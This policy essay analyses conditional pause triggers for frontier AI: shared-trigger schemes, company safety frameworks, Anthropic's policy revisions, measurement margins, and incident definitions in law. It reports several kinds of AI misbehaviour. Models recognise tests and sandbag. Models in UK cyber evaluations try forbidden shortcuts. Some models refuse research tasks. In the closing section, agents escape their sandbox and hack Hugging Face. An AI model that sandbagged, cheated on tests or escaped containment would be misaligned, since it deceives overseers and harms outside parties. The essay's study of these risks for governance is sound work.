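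The scheme has five steps. First, developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Second, whenever a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and holds back related publications. Third, the other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. Fourth, the developer locks the model down, investigates why it failed and puts safeguards in place. Fifth, the developers resume the paused work only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

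The developers would also restrict access to similar models they had already released. They cannot do this once the public has downloaded the weights, so Alaga and Schuett ask participants not to publish the weights of frontier models.

The scheme comes in four versions:

- Voluntary: each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and public pressure is the only enforcement.
- Collective agreement: participating developers agree beforehand to pause under certain conditions.
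- Shared auditor: one auditor tests the models of several developers, all of which have agreed to pause if any model fails.
- Law: developers have a legal duty to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

A shared trigger removes the penalty for pausing alone and also makes companies more likely to notice a danger. Suppose four companies have equally dangerous models, and each company's tests have a 60% chance of revealing the danger. With separate triggers, each company has a 40% chance of continuing without noticing it. With a shared trigger, all four continue only if every company's tests miss the danger, which happens 2.6% of the time (0.4^4) if the misses are independent. Real tests resemble one another, so the benefit would be smaller.

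The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of companies. If each company's tests have a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model as dangerous, there is nearly a 19% chance that at least one false alarm will pause all four. Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold because the pause is intrusive, but they also want to avoid missing dangerous models. They leave open where the threshold should be and how alike two models must be to count as "similar". If a rival's model failed a test, a company would have a strong incentive to argue that its own model was different.

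The scheme also gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly, since a company that finds a danger has to stop its own work. If a shared auditor runs the tests, the company no longer decides how thorough they are. A shared auditor might also reduce the risk that rivals break antitrust law by agreeing to hold back their products, which Alaga and Schuett consider one of the main obstacles.

### What companies have promised

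Companies have written their own frameworks, and none has bound itself to stop because of a rival's test result alone. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that followed a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on each criterion, giving higher scores for firm commitments ("we will") than for tentative ones ("we may consider"). They supported each score with a quotation and their reasons, and two other researchers reviewed all the scores.

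Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company could have scored 54% by copying the best existing clause on every point.

Stelling and colleagues think a framework should commit the company to pausing if it cannot bring its safeguards up to the level its thresholds require. They treat this as part of risk analysis and evaluation, the weakest of their four areas. The median score there was 17%, and the best clauses combined reached only 39%. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when discussing a pause, and often leave unclear who has the final say. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether a threshold is in the right place.

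These scores measure what companies wrote down rather than how they behave, so a careless company with a detailed document would score well. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped the Emirati company G42 with its framework, and G42 came third.

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, scored only 11% overall but had a much more concrete halt clause than most. Magic would halt further development if its models passed 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, before it had tests for dangerous capabilities ready. But programming skill is only a loose proxy for danger, and the halt would end once the tests were ready, regardless of their results.

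OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. For self-improvement, one sign of the Critical level is that, for several months, each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

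Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" as triggers. One early example, which Karnofsky quotes, was a model "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". By 2025 the company also covered manipulation, cyberattacks and machine-learning research, a wider range than any of its peers. Reaching a level leads to a response plan, which may include pausing deployment or development. Stelling and colleagues marked Google DeepMind down for relying heavily on tentative wording like this.

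| Company and version | What it looks for | Level that counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated AI research | A written description for each threat | Safeguards and public reports; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement | High or Critical | Safeguards before release at High; a halt at Critical until safeguard standards exist |
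| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, machine-learning research | Critical capability levels | A response plan, possibly with a halt |
| Magic, 2024 | Programming ability | 50% on LiveCodeBench | A halt until danger tests are ready |

A company can also remove a threshold. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds, and according to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber tests when it came out in July 2025. xAI published the final framework in August without the draft's thresholds.

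### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. In Anthropic's words, quoted by PC Gamer, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models advance faster than its safety work. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, kept the promise to pause but loosened the measurements. Anthropic replaced its list of predefined tests with a requirement that staff make a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also dropped the sixfold compute buffer that was supposed to separate a tested model from a dangerous one. Anthropic said that fixed tests go out of date quickly and that nobody could yet say with confidence how large the buffer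 should be.

Anthropic had also struggled to follow the first version. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer. It considered the resulting risk minimal.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still contained the public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3, from February 2026, ended that commitment. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call this the policy's most significant update so far.

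Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. A more technical reason was that specific lists of safeguards for future models had proved too rigid.

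The policy now has separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second column is much more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay development or deployment in only two situations, both of which require a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research:

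- Anthropic has such a model or will have one very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

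The first of these pauses can last only as long as Anthropic's lead. If a rival is six months behind, Anthropic could resume after six months without having solved anything. This limit follows from the company's argument that a pause would make nobody safer if it let careless rivals take over. But the old promise mattered most once a rival had caught up, which is when the new one lapses. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before competition forced it to.

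Earlier versions of the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise it, including when rivals made no similar promise. Some outsiders still took it as binding, and one critic recalled more than a dozen times when employees had described it that way. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which was hardly in doubt and gives outsiders nothing to check.

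### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic soon applied the new policy to its threshold for automated AI research, which can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, relative to both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended pace it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to speed up progress further.

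Doubling here means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year, not 18-fold.

The July 2026 revision clarified that the threshold is not met if a slowdown from another cause offsets the acceleration from AI. For example, AI tools might double what researchers achieve while a chip shortage cancels out the gain, leaving overall progress constant. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a constant trend might simply continue. This is a reasonable reading of the danger, but it means that AI could take over most of the research without meeting the threshold until the supply of chips recovers.

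By the summer, Anthropic's models were close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic's regular public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. With the ninefold baseline from the example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, instead of the 81-fold gain from a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

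On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended investor prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on its current models. A day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not seem to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. By the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders cannot easily check a forecast, and Zinner notes that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

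Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop, and the company said it was still evaluating the implications. Its plans at this level include ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and logs of all critical AI development work, with AI systems searching the logs for signs of sabotage. It must also report on this work and have at least one outside expert review the reports. Both promises to delay apply only to a model that Anthropic considers "highly capable", and then depend on what it knows about its rivals. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether its risk assessment is adequate.

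In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz had expected that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, a lab would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. Anthropic instead declared the threshold met, and the version from July was still in force in early December. However, the declaration had little consequence for Anthropic because the policy no longer called for a pause when the threshold was met.

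Anthropic slowed down slightly at the end of November, though not because the policy required it. Parekh reports that it postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted at the same time applies to every model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", so it is a small capability trigger with a low threshold, and the only condition for ending the wait is that the 14 days have passed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plans to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50, but after reading the details he changed the 50 to 85.

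## Measurement error and how early a capability trigger must fire

Every company threshold depends on measuring what a model can do. A test may pass a dangerous model as safe if it understates the model's ability, or delay a harmless one if it overstates it. Several known errors lead to understatement, so a trigger has to fire well below the level of capability that people fear. How far below depends on the size of the error, the speed of progress and the time it takes to stop.

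### Where test results go wrong

The most common problem is weak elicitation, where testers fail to draw out everything a model can do. Heron's rise from 7 passes to 10 came entirely from better testing. Outside testers are also often short of time and access. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and received a little extra information from Anthropic. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, tests and information to answer confidently.

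Refusals have a similar effect. Two Claude models from late 2025 often declined research tasks from testers, and those refusals don't show whether the models could have done the work. To encourage thorough testing, the researcher behind the 2023 ladder suggested hiring at least three auditors per model and splitting the fee according to how much performance each elicits.

Tests also saturate, which means the best models pass nearly everything in them. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. After that, a test can show that a model is above some level but not how far above. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by the hours a human expert would need. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval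 from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than fourteen months of progress. A regulator with a limit of 20 hours could not have told whether the model was over it.

Similarly, METR could not put an upper bound on Mythos 5's ability, even with its hardest tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) adds that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

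Even a test on which models are far from the maximum score may be a poor measure of the real threat. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, points out that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. METR's November update included tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of the models met the standard for an employee.

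A trigger that relies on coding scores may therefore fire long before a model can run a research programme. The gap is probably smaller for cyberattacks, because a computer can check whether an attack works. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

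### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a dangerous-capability test may underperform and so conceal what it can do, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a guide from the policy think tank IAPS. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, evaluated ten ways of detecting it. Its paper, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, warns that sandbagging could lead to wrong safety assessments and policy decisions.

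More realistic tests can reduce how often models suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute simulated a coding agent at work inside an AI company, building on Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing tool. Models considered whether they were being tested much less often in the simulation than in Petri itself. But a model that seldom mentions tests may still be able to recognise them. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility unprompted less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, yet both could distinguish tests from other work. The institute tested four models in these experiments and found no confirmed case of sabotage.

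Testers can also look directly for sandbagging, or strategic underperformance. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to review the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote out during its tests, which helped METR conclude that sandbagging was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. A company might also train a model to underperform in order to avoid tighter limits. To check for this, the AI Futures Project suggests fine-tuning the model on the relevant tasks, because a little practice should quickly bring out an ability the model already has. It also suggests having AI auditors search the company's research for signs that the model was trained to underperform.

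Cheating can instead inflate scores. In the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, a model has to find hidden strings in a simulated environment by an approved route. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried shortcuts or forbidden actions, and that GPT-5.4 did so about 14% of the time. If the graders don't notice, they credit the model with a skill it may lack.

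### False alarms and misses

Suppose regulators test 20 models, of which 4 are dangerous. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, regulators miss 0.8 of the 4 dangerous models and needlessly halt 1.6 of the 16 safe ones. A third of the halts (1.6 out of 4.8) are mistakes, and about one in 19 of the models that go ahead is dangerous.

Regulators can reduce either error by moving the pass mark, the score at which a model counts as dangerous, but doing so increases the other. The rates in the low and high rows below are also invented.

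| Pass mark | Share of dangerous models caught | Share of safe models flagged | Dangerous models missed | Safe models halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 30% | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| High | 50% | 2% | 2.0 | 0.3 |

Going from the middle mark to the low one prevents 0.6 misses and causes 3.2 more needless halts. This is worthwhile if a miss does more than about five times as much harm as a needless halt. People who agree on how accurate a test is can still want very different thresholds because they disagree about this ratio. One may expect a miss to end in a pandemic, while another expects a halt to hand the lead to a careless rival.

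The share of false alarms also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 1 of the 20 were dangerous, the middle mark would halt an average of 1.9 safe models and 0.8 dangerous ones, so 70% of halts would be mistakes. A trigger adopted before dangerous models are common will mostly halt harmless ones at first, and it needs enough political support to stay in force despite those mistakes.

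These figures assume that misses are random and independent, so a second test could catch a model that the first one missed. If a model reliably recognises tests and underperforms on them, the second test will probably miss it too.

### The safety margin

The safety margin is the distance between the level at which a trigger fires and the level believed dangerous. Three quantities determine how large it has to be:

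- d, the number of months in which capability doubles
- g, the factor by which tests understate capability
- t, the number of months between crossing the threshold and actually halting, including the wait for the next test, the analysis, the decision and any appeal

Let D be the dangerous level and L the test reading at which the trigger fires. When testers read L, the model's true level is g × L. During the next t months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(t/d). To halt in time, regulators need

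g × L × 2^(t/d) ≤ D.

Taking logarithms to base 2 shows that the trigger must sit at least

log2(g) + t/d

doublings below the dangerous level. With d = 4, g = 2 and t = 6, that is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 doublings. Since 2^2.5 is about 5.7, the trigger has to fire at roughly one sixth of the dangerous level.

If danger starts at a time horizon of 160 hours, a month of full-time work, the trigger belongs at 28 hours. When the tests read 28 hours, the true horizon is 57 hours, and six months later it is 160. Different assumptions move the trigger a long way:

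| Assumptions | d | g | t | Margin in doublings | Trigger if danger starts at 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 28 hours |
| Halt within a month | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 67 hours |
| Slower progress | 7 | 2 | 6 | 1.9 | 44 hours |
| Faster progress | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 10 hours |
| Larger measurement error | 4 | 5.5 | 6 | 4 | 10 hours |

The last row gives the error regulators would have to allow for if Opus 4.6's true horizon had been 66 hours, the top of Cotra's range, instead of 12.

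A workable trigger is therefore much more restrictive than "stop when a model becomes dangerous" suggests. If the 12 hours that Cotra gave in March doubled every four months, the figure would reach about 57 hours by December 2026, twice the trigger in the starting case. On these assumptions, the pause should already have begun. In the 2023 debate, a critic of conditional pauses had asked whether tests with a proper margin shouldn't have fired already.

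A light-touch trigger is justified only if danger starts well above 160 hours, tests are more accurate than this, or companies can stop faster. Faster stopping is probably the easiest of these to arrange in advance. If a halt is automatic and takes effect within a month, the trigger can allow models more than twice as capable as it could if stopping took half a year.

A wide margin also halts development earlier than necessary if the tests turn out to be accurate. In the starting case, if g is really 1, the halt comes four months too early, when the model has reached only half the dangerous level.

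### Which measure to use

Tests for a single threat have the clearest link to harm, but each threat needs its own margin. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the length of cyber tasks models can complete has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a doubling time of eight months for performance in some areas. With that doubling time and the other numbers unchanged, the margin shrinks to 1.75 doublings, and the trigger can be set at about 30% of the dangerous level instead of 18%.

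Automated AI research is especially hard to test from outside. METR had an unusual amount of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the evidence had several plausible readings. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A regulator with only the published version could not have checked whether a trigger based on automated AI research should fire.

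METR's time horizon is easier to turn into a number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons at 50% and 80% reliability, based on over a hundred software tasks. The horizon's doubling time has fallen. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put it at about seven months since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated about 135 days for 2025, and Newsroom America gives four months.

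METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single model's score. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, although some of these times come from only a few attempts or a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included that uncertainty in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months of progress. A trigger with a fixed threshold depends on the horizon itself, so this larger error affects when it fires.

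The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, giving more weight to the most informative ones. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150. At launch, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate, so the index should stay useful longer than any single test.

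A single overall score can also obscure the specific ability that matters for a trigger. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its field, so a model built for biology could stay below a threshold based on the overall score. Developers can also optimise for the benchmarks.

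Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together when new results arrive, so existing scores change. In 2026 it also changed its statistical method to estimate uncertainty better (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Tim H (2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*) found that the new version depends on how it treats perfect scores. A law that used the index would have to specify which version applies.

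The AI Futures Project still sees the index as a possible regulatory measure, ideally one that focuses on risky abilities and includes some private benchmarks that companies cannot train for. Keeping benchmarks private also makes them harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic already has a version with internal benchmarks, but *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* criticizes the company for publishing the results only as a hard-to-read plot.

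*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, November 2026) proposed using the index to trigger spending instead of a pause. Companies would put a quarter of their compute into safety by the time models reach 205 points, and more after that. The share is based on nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of capital costs. To set the threshold, ptd starts from a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which did about $3–6 billion of damage when the best public model scored 169, and assumes that the danger doubles every 5 points. The 36 points from 169 to 205 amount to 7.2 doublings, which multiply the damage by nearly 150, to around the $700 billion that ptd gives for Chernobyl.

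ptd calls this heavily simplified and inaccurate. Neither disaster tells us much about how danger rises with a benchmark score. The more serious problem is that 205 is very late. The AI Futures Project's model puts AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything at about 210 points, only one doubling higher. If that were the dangerous level, a margin of 2.5 doublings would place the trigger at 197.5. ptd admits that 25% at such a late stage looks feeble next to plans that would cut research below 20% of compute, but thinks companies might actually agree to it and that it would set a precedent. Claude Fable 5.2, at 174 points according to Bogaart and colleagues, would not set off either version.

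Any margin in doublings or points also assumes that equal steps on the scale mean equal steps in ability. *General capability* disputes this for both METR's measure and the ECI, and suggests that the acceleration both showed in 2024 may be a shared artefact of measurement. If steps are unequal, the last doubling before a dangerous ability could bring a larger gain than the previous three together.

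### Setting the line by breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 defines the trigger by time instead of by a capability score. It borrows from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The overseers of a pause would estimate how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a gravely dangerous one, meaning one that can improve itself fully autonomously or help carry out a biological attack. The estimate should be at least two to three years, so that even if it is badly wrong, governments have about one year to notice and react.

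In the formula, t becomes the breakout time. With t = 24, d = 4 and g = 2, the margin is 7 doublings, and the line falls below 1% of the dangerous level. But a secret team would have far fewer chips than a leading company. If chip controls lengthened the team's doubling time to 12 months, the margin would be 3 doublings, and the line would be at one eighth of the dangerous level. Governments can therefore permit better models if they allow fewer chips. In the proposal's example, a pause at GPT-6 might give the same breakout time as a pause at the older Claude Fable 5.0 that allowed twice as many chips.

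This design requires companies to give up things they already have. Its author thought fully autonomous self-improvement was only one to two years away, and so leaned towards destroying the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models. Destroying them would set everyone back only to the level of the best openly available models, which the author estimated were six to eight months behind.

Breakout time is also harder to estimate for AI than for uranium. A better model can help build its successor, so the last stretch may go fastest, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't speed up enrichment of the rest. If the first doubling took 4 months and each one after that took 20% less time, a year would bring 4.1 doublings instead of 3. The doubling times would add up to less than 20 months however many doublings followed, so no margin could cover a two-year delay. METR sees a good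 argument that time horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, but notes that there is little data on how much faster.

### Sudden jumps and progress elsewhere

Any fixed margin will be too small if capability jumps far enough between two tests. The evidence on such jumps is mixed. ryan_greenblatt saw no very large ones in 2025, despite much bigger training runs. But in January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time managed about five hours, and its successor, released two and a half months later, reached 12. At face value, that is a doubling every two months, a pace that would require a margin of four doublings. Fable 5.2 scored ten points above the 164 that Lee gives for Fable 5.1, or about two doublings at the original exchange rate, though part of the difference may come from recalculating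 the index.

Progress elsewhere can also undo a pause that starts on time. Suppose a model fails a test, and regulators then ban training runs that use more than a fifth of the compute used to train it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, another developer could legally match that model after about 18 months. If it falls sixtyfold a year, the highest rate Barnett cites, this would take less than five months. People might also improve models that companies had already released.

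The pseudonymous researcher replied in 2023 that testing should continue after a pause begins. Regulators would keep watching the strongest models, tighten the limits as methods improve, and withdraw a released model if users push its capabilities past the threshold. The researcher added that better algorithms would also undermine an unconditional pause. The critic answered that an unconditional pause at least starts with the largest margin available, which matters most to someone who expects sudden jumps in capability.

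Continued testing works well when progress is gradual, because each new result lets regulators adjust the threshold before any developer reaches a dangerous level of capability. It helps much less if a single training run can cross the whole margin between the threshold and that level. Withdrawing a model also depends on keeping its weights private, as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

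## Triggers based on observed harm

A harm trigger applies only after an AI system has done damage, so nobody has to estimate from tests what a model could do. The process starts when someone reports an event, such as a death or a break-in. An authority then measures how serious it was, establishes whether an AI system caused it, and compares the result with a threshold set in advance. If the event exceeds the threshold, the developer must stop training, withdraw the model (a rollback), or both.

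In the Heron example, criminals attacked the hospital in November, but the trigger didn't fire until February because investigators needed that long to establish the cause. The evidence is often split between people who don't know about each other. Hospital staff know that patients died but may not know that a model was involved, while the developer has the model's logs but may never have heard of the hospital.

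### Four kinds of harm

The most literal harm trigger counts deaths or money lost. Several laws set such thresholds, but only to decide when a company must file a report. No well-known pause proposal specifies how many deaths or how much damage should stop training, or which training runs should stop. The European Commission has the closest legal power. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to recall general-purpose models as an enforcement measure, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission chooses when to use this power, so no incident triggers a recall automatically.

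A second version of this trigger would pause development after a near miss. The original bill for New York's RAISE Act, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), had a suitable definition, but used it for a duty to report rather than a pause. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, a forum copy of an inquiry into the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, suggested compulsory outside investigations above a predetermined severity, which would not be a pause either.

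A third version would fire when the rate of smaller incidents rises. No pause proposal seems to use this trigger, though some of the data exists. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The OECD runs a monitor that finds incidents in news reports. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), covers both a hack and a company's response to it, so a careless count could include the same event twice. Heavier press coverage would also raise the count even if models behaved no worse.

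A trigger based on the rate of incidents can also fire by chance. Suppose a company has an average of four independent incidents a month, and a pause begins in any month with eight or more. Even if the underlying rate stays the same, each month has about a 5% chance of reaching eight, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 47%. A threshold of 12 cuts that yearly chance to about 1%, but if the true rate then doubled to eight a month, the trigger would take nine months on average to fire. Real incidents also come in clusters. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a rate trigger would need a rule for whether to count that as one incident or 700.

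The fourth version concerns harm spread across a whole society, such as job losses. It also does not seem to have a worked-out pause trigger. The state laws would not provide one, because their figures apply to damage from a single incident. A trigger based on unemployment would have to separate the effect of AI from that of a recession, which could take economists years. Stopping training would do little for people who had already lost their jobs, since employers could keep using the models they had. The rule would have to restrict use, or take effect early enough to prevent the next round of losses.

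### What counts as an incident in law

The most detailed American definitions come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

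- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, information that people could find elsewhere, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

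A "critical safety incident" is then any of four events:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

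Only the last can happen without harm. The bill was originally broader, but lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a California Assembly analysis.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered thefts and escapes of model weights, critical failures of safety controls, unauthorised use, and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. These events counted only if they provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The first version also barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm, whether or not an incident had occurred. The final version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), adopts California's definitions almost word for word, and its transparency and reporting rules contain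 no such bar. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The EU sets a much lower bar. Article 3(49) of the AI Act, quoted in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU's voluntary code for developers of the most capable models, adds deadlines and defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise".

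| Text | Least harm that counts | What counts without harm | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | One injury after loss of control or misuse of weights; otherwise more than 50 people or $1 billion | Deception of the developer that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act, first version | 100 people or $1 billion | Escapes, thefts, failed controls and similar events that show increased risk | 72 hours |
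| RAISE Act, final version | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger |
| EU AI Act and code | One death, or serious harm of another listed kind | Nothing by itself; reports on serious incidents include data on near misses | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Meeting one of these definitions triggers a report but not a pause. The EU goes somewhat further for AI systems in high-risk uses. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that a report under Article 73 leads to an investigation and corrective measures. These could in principle include withdrawing the system, but the deadlines apply to the report.

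### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block such work switched off. It ran tens of thousands of agents (copies of models working on their own) and meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. Some had accidentally received impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

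Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the breach to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause on 21 July.

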